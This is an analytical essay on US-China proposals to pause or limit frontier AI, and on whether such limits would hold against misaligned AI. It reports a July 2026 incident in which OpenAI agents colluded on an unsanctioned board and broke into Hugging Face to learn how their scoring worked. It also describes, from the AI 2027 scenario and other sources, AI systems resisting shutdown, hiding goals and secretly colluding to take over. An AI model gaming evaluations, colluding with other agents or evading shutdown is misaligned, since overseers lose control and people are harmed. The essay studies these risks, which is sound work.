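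None of these changes alone would be enough for Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a five-year pause by the United States and China. Limiting new chips as well as training would help, because in the model the response time shrinks only as compute grows.

Washington could offer to let China buy as many chips as American companies have in exchange for the pause. In the model, equal compute lets the follower close the same six-month gap in 4.4 months instead of 12. Preventing a secret advance then takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and 4.4 months is below the 6.9 months at which cooperation breaks down in the main example. The United States would do better to offer lower tariffs, access to its markets or a share in the benefits of American AI, which would make second place more attractive without making it easier to cheat.

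Gan's result depends on assumed values for what each country gains from cooperating. Gan also notes that both countries could still race even when an agreement is possible.

### A pact without trust

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a pact in which the two governments agree in advance to slow or pause certain kinds of development if specified warning signs appear. The pact would not freeze development now or permanently limit its speed. Her examples include rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does unaided, increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, and unusual jumps in the use of computing power. The governments would not need to agree about censorship, privacy or military policy, because neither gains from losing control of its own systems.

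Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She wants detection to be likely enough, and the consequences of cheating damaging enough, that each country would comply out of self-interest. She used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering. Its members inspect one another's laws and publish lists of countries that fall short, and banks then become wary of those countries. This pressure works on small countries, which depend heavily on foreign banks. The United States and China are much harder to punish in this way, so each would have to deter the other mainly by threatening to resume its own project.

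The pact eases but doesn't solve the second-place problem. China could sign without giving up its chance to overtake, since the limits might take effect when it was level or ahead. But the leader will probably reach the warning signs first. If the limits then apply only to the leader, Washington will object, and if they apply to both countries, China will be held in second place, which it refused to accept.

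Some of the signs may already have appeared. OpenAI's agents complete a growing share of research tasks unaided, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were mainly trying to learn how an evaluation was scored. Negotiators would have to either have both countries slow down at once or set the thresholds above today's incidents. Higher thresholds would be easier to agree on but would leave less time to react.

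### The calls to slow down

Pressure for some kind of limit grew quickly in 2026, much of it from the American companies themselves. About 1,337 people, many of them employees of leading AI companies, signed a statement reproduced in Clark's *Import AI 467*. The signatories included chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown, though they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They explained that competition discourages any company or country from slowing alone.

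In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and publicly called for "pacing the frontier". As Wagman recounts, he pointed to the speed at which AI was taking over AI research and to the break-in at Hugging Face. He proposed action inside the companies, then among companies and governments, and finally worldwide, including China. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported the call. Many Americans seem to agree. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly.

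Wagman says it was once fair to suspect that the companies' warnings served their commercial interests, but thinks the events of September made this much harder to believe. Chinese officials have more reason than she does to remain suspicious, because the companies asking for a slower race are the ones leading it, and Anthropic has also argued for tighter chip controls on China.

When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). About a week later he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and instead announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six large American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI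 safety* (2026). The accord does not bind Chinese companies, so it gives neither government the assurance that a mutual limit would provide.

### What the two governments have agreed

The two governments nevertheless agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to start new talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Former American officials told Chow that such talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and weaknesses. Washington therefore has a reason to attend even if it doesn't want a limit, and Beijing has a reason to be careful about what it reveals.

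At the September summit, the two governments created a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except for the dialogue's name. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said that both sides would use Trump's term. China's State Council nevertheless called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

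Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. It might help in the crisis described earlier, in which Beijing suspects that an American laboratory has begun an intelligence explosion and wants to warn the White House. But Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each country would have to tell the other, so a government could decide in good faith that a laboratory's secret progress was not an incident.

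In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings between the two countries and expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Shared tests would help prepare for a pact like Wagman's, since two governments can hardly agree that a warning sign has appeared if they measure it differently. Bessent did not propose a limit, and he told his audience to have "no illusions" about the countries' differences.

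Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The main result on AI was an agreement that, according to Bessent, humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He described it both as covering "any military decisions" and as preventing AI from acting alone in "major military actions", which is a much narrower promise. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

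The promise extends one from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that a human must control any decision to use nuclear weapons (China Focus, *The Window Before the Workarounds*, 2026). Both agreements could make an accidental war less likely, but neither restricts superintelligence projects, because a laboratory can train a dangerous model without giving it control of a weapon.

Accounts of the rest of the meeting differ. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and to maintain their tariff truce. In the Reuters story that AsiaOne carried, whether the truce would continue still depended on a later meeting, and Bessent mentioned no guardrails beyond the military ones. BigGo Finance also reports that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence with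 strong interest but did not discuss a definition. Since Trump uses the term for AI in general, this doesn't show that they discussed systems far beyond human ability.

Neither account mentions a cap on training, computing power or automated AI research. The new American rule on overseas data centres came out days before the meeting. In principle, Washington could have tested Goldstein and Salib's idea on a small scale by offering to relax the rule in return for a slowdown. Bessent instead presented the rule as a way to restrict China's remote access to chips.

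### China's position

In official statements, China welcomes cooperation but does not offer to slow its developers. Before the September summit, the state news agency Xinhua described the two sides' exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive" in a report carried by China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The AI talks took place alongside trade consultations, so Chinese negotiators may expect progress on one to depend on the other. After the summit, China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

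The clearest sign of concern came in a November essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

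The essay matters because a government that fears the race itself needs less pressure to leave it, as the example with 60% risk showed. The journal's main readers are Party officials, so the warning is less likely to be a bluff to slow the Americans down. But the essay is not a policy, and a leader who believed it could conclude either that both countries should stop or that China should hurry to build a system it could control before the Americans built one they couldn't control.

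Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, published around the May summit, includes a remark made in Beijing that suggests how the second-place problem looks from there. The American columnist recalls telling a Chinese counterpart how long the United States and the Soviet Union had taken to build nuclear coordination after the Cuban missile crisis. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." A Chinese official may associate such agreements with the side that lost, even though arms control did not cause the Soviet collapse. The remark is one person's, reported secondhand, and may not represent Xi's view.

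### Congress and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In Washington, the strongest support for a limit comes from opponents of the president. The bill that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced in September would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. In November, Casar said a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, would be a priority in the next Congress. In a Senate speech in early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again urged a pause and a ban, *Newsweek* reported.

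Trump could veto either measure, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him. The narrower ban might attract more votes, and it would be closer to the red line that Hendrycks and Khoja want China and the United States to adopt.

An American ban would show Beijing that the United States was willing to accept the limit it was asking China to adopt, which a threat alone cannot show. But if the ban took effect whatever China did, China could gain from the American slowdown without giving anything in return. Congress could avoid this by writing a law that applied only once China had adopted an equivalent limit, much like Irving's conditional pause. Even this law would need some means of inspection, because American courts and companies would have to wait for someone to certify that China was complying.

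### The choice facing Washington in December

American policy in December is moving towards tighter controls, though not consistently. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes two approaches to China, one transactional and the other based on strict enforcement of chip and compute controls, and says a middle course is more likely. That middle course would be a weak basis for Goldstein and Salib's threat. Controls with large gaps still give China a reason to build its own chips, but they do not reduce its chances in the race enough for it to accept second place.

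Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) wrote two days later in *No Red Flags* that the United States had begun to escalate and that Congress was preparing more legislation on chips. Laws would make the threat more credible because a president could not drop them in exchange for soybean purchases. They would also make it harder for him to promise relief if China agreed to slow down.

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where the main unresolved issues are tariff cuts and the truce. A limit on superintelligence would go far beyond anything they have agreed so far. A more realistic next step would be to decide which incidents to raise through the new channel, and whether a laboratory must report handing its research over to AI.

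## Whether restrictions would hold against the AI systems themselves

Smugglers, spies and officials who hide chips are about as capable as the people trying to catch them. A misaligned superintelligence would be far more capable than those enforcers, and it would have its own reasons to evade restrictions.

### Before and after

In online notes to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI distinguish two periods (quoted in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*). In the first, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals, and in the second, it could kill everyone if it preferred to. Adler's *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that engineers can test their methods only in the first period, but in the second period those methods have to work on the first try.

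An argument Yudkowsky and Soares make about alignment also applies to restrictions. People design a limit to prevent the kinds of cheating they can think of, but a superintelligence would look for others. If it found one, it might also be able to stop people from repairing the limit. On this view, restrictions can work only by keeping a misaligned superintelligence from existing. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft agreement accordingly describes the aim as "breathing room", partly for research into safe design.

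| Means | Before a misaligned superintelligence exists | Once one is running |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold chips | Slows the project | The system already has the chips it runs on |
| Guard models | Keeps thieves out | The model has its own reasons to get out |
| Sabotage or attack | Can interrupt training | Copies may be running elsewhere |
| Agree on mutual limits | Inspectors watch human engineers | The system may mislead the inspectors |

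Rendall and colleagues call it a fallacy that people could simply switch off a superintelligence. It could copy itself, persuade people to leave it running, or break into critical systems to gain bargaining power. Strong AI systems already run across many computers, so there is no single machine to switch off, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). OpenAI is working towards "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". If a rogue system had already spread, stopping it might mean shutting down large parts of the internet, according to a Vox article on the work of RAND's Michael Vermeer. Officials would hesitate to do that on ambiguous evidence, because so much else depends on the internet.

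The argument is strong if the system is superintelligent and misaligned. But a review in Lawfare points out that the book does not settle whether such a system would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what would happen before anyone built it.

### Chips and power

A superintelligence would still need chips and electricity. A system the size of the illustrative model described earlier, which fits on 16 H100s, could run about 60 copies of itself on 1,000 unregistered chips, with each copy working on many tasks at once. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, it could run about 6,000 copies. If governments knew where nearly all the chips were, an escaped system would have much less computing power than the defenders, at least until it found more efficient algorithms.

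But the system might not need to escape. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a fictional account of how superhuman AI might arrive, describes a misaligned model that stays in its developer's data centre. People give it more responsibility as long as it seems obedient. It waits because open revolt would be risky while people could still cut its power, and because it needs them until robots can build and run its factories. This dependence would give people time to discover the problem, but they would have to look for it.

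People could also make power grids and other vital systems harder to attack. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* discusses a RAND paper that is optimistic about using practical safeguards to protect American infrastructure from a superintelligence. If that optimism is justified, the safeguards would work no matter who built the superintelligence, even a rival that had ignored every restriction. But the timing argument applies here too, because engineers would have to design the safeguards before they had faced such an attacker.

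### Time to react

If AI improves gradually, people may first meet misaligned systems they can still defeat, such as those described earlier that act too soon. *A non-review* accepts that this could give a warning, but argues that a system with a 95% chance of success would still be something new.

The usefulness of a warning also depends on how much time is left. In *AI 2027*, AI systems take about a year to go from doing most of an engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the change could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. MIRI's draft agreement allows 120 days just to register large groups of chips. Five years might be enough to negotiate such an agreement and correct its mistakes, but in the fastest case the change would be over before the registration deadline.

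### The July 2026 incident

The break-in at Hugging Face is a warning of this kind. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated it. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), mainly covers the week from 7 to 13 July.

OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks, and they looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the automated scoring worked.

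The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and together they made progress that one agent probably could not have made alone. At least one refused because it considered the activity malicious, according to an excerpt in a LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*.

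Current AI systems can therefore cooperate in breaking rules on a scale their developer did not intend. The incident is much weaker evidence that they have lasting goals or want to take power. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the investigation that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The agents' activity also fell sharply as many of their runs ended, so most still depended on the time and computing power that OpenAI had given them.

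The investigators had only six days at OpenAI, and the company set the scope and could remove confidential information. They did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or the intrusion into its own systems, which continued after 13 July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR also wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs cause such behaviour. Without knowing the cause, nobody can be confident that a repair will last.

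The incident gives some support to people who expect warnings, since it happened before anyone had built a superintelligence and led OpenAI to change its shutdown procedures. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, calls it a major warning shot in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, but says it might be the last. A more capable system with the same tendencies could leave less evidence.

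### Bargaining between humans and AI

Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies Fearon's bargaining theory, described earlier, to conflict between people and AI systems. Let p be humanity's chance of winning a war and d the share of resources that the war would destroy. The winner takes what is left, so war is worth

p(1 − d) to humanity and (1 − p)(1 − d) to the AI

If p is 50% and d is 20%, each side expects 40% of the original resources from fighting. Both would prefer any split that gave humanity between 40% and 60%.

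But the two sides could disagree about their chances. With d at 20%, if each thought it had a 70% chance of winning, each would expect 56% from war, and no deal could give both that much. The same is true whenever their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 125%. Goldstein expects large disagreements, because test scores are hard to translate into military strength and nobody has fought such a war. Many people may also assume that AI will always be docile, and so put the human side's chance of victory close to 100%.

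The commitment problem would arise too, with the AI as the rising power. Suppose the AI agreed to an off switch that raised humanity's chance of winning a fight from 50% to 90%. People could then offer the AI as little as 8% of what is at stake in the next negotiation, although it can expect 40% from fighting now. The AI would have little reason to agree to the switch unless it could trust people not to use their new advantage. People would face the same problem if they let the AI improve itself.

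Even if a war began, both sides might want to limit it. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Holding back therefore makes sense only for a side that thinks the other will probably do the same. Human armies often rely on obvious boundaries, such as sparing cities or not using nuclear weapons. An AI might have no cities or civilians that people could spare in return, and its data centres might be inside human cities.

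Goldstein suggests developing better ways to measure AI abilities, trading with AI systems, granting them political rights, and even giving them a territory of their own, such as Antarctica. He would also cap increases in their abilities, so his bargaining plan itself depends on a restriction.

His model covers AI systems about as powerful as humans, and he says it does not apply to far more powerful ones. The formula helps to explain why. If humanity's chance of winning a war fell to 1%, people could expect at most 1% of the resources from fighting, and the AI would have little reason to offer them more or to keep its word afterwards. Bargaining might help with the systems that come before superintelligence, but it is a poor substitute for preventing a misaligned superintelligence.

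Threatening a system that is already powerful may also provoke it. Totschnig (2023) argues in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence* that an AI might try to eliminate people if it saw them as a threat to its existence. Rendall and colleagues warn that each side might want to strike first even if both preferred to cooperate.

### How rivalry hides a failure at home

Rivalry could lead a government to blame the other country for an attack that an AI carried out on its own. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise, run four times, in which participants played senior American officials after a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Officials who wrongly blamed China might retaliate against it when they needed its help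 to find the escaped system. Many participants also thought that if a rogue AI was responsible, an effective response might be nearly impossible because the AI had spread so widely.

Fear of a rival can also make a developer ignore warnings about its own system. In *AI 2027*, the safety team at a fictional American company, OpenBrain, finds signs that its best model is working against the company. A Chinese competitor is two months behind, so an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using the model. When China later offers major concessions in exchange for a pause, OpenBrain's leaders argue to the president against stopping while they are winning.

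The July incident began in an American company's own test, so no export control on China would have prevented it. Greenblatt notes that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May.

A rival government might take in an escaped AI system. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor, who suggests that a superintelligence could send its code to foreign governments and promise to help them dominate the world. If one government accepted, the United States could shut down every copy on its own territory and still not contain the system. The new incident channel between the United States and China would help only if the government that had lost control was willing to admit it.

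### The settlement in *AI 2027*

In the darker of the scenario's two endings, OpenBrain's misaligned model secretly designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve the model's interests. China's leading system, DeepCent-2, is also misaligned. It recognises what Agent-5 is doing, and the two agree to support each other against humans. Each then persuades its country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons, which leads to a huge arms build-up.

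In 2029 the two systems propose a peace deal in which both countries replace them with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, whose goal is supposedly for both nations to flourish. The United States installs it under international monitoring. But Consensus-1 serves a compromise between the two AIs' goals, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

The systems' motive makes sense in Goldstein's terms, since a war between them would destroy resources both want. A joint successor would also solve their commitment problem. Once a system built to keep the bargain had replaced them both, neither would have to trust the other's promises. If one side broke the deal when the replacement was 30% complete, it would have to fight both its rival and the 30% of its own infrastructure that the successor had already taken over.

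Most of the steps are conjecture:

| Step | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| A company keeps using a suspect model because a rival is close | Plausible, since AI company employees already say that competition discourages slowing down |
| The model has lasting goals of its own and hides them | Conjecture; the July agents mostly wanted a passing score |
| It designs a successor that serves those goals | Conjecture |
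| The American and Chinese systems make a secret deal | Conjecture; the agents that cooperated in July all belonged to one company and had a common aim |
| A joint successor reliably carries out the deal | Conjecture; *AI 2027* describes designing one as impossible today |
| The successor kills people | Conjecture that depends on the steps before it |

Kokotajlo and colleagues compare guessing a superhuman AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player, and they wrote a second ending to *AI 2027* in which humans stay in control. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, but a note to the scenario gives median estimates from 2028 to 2035. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes another assumption by giving OpenBrain two strong American competitors only a month behind.

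Even without the secret deal in the scenario, inspectors could confirm that both countries had installed the agreed model, but they could not determine what it would do once nobody could replace it. A treaty that limits chips and training largely avoids this problem, because inspectors do not have to judge an AI's goals. The problem remains if the treaty leaves enforcement to an advanced AI, or if inspectors rely on one to detect cheating.
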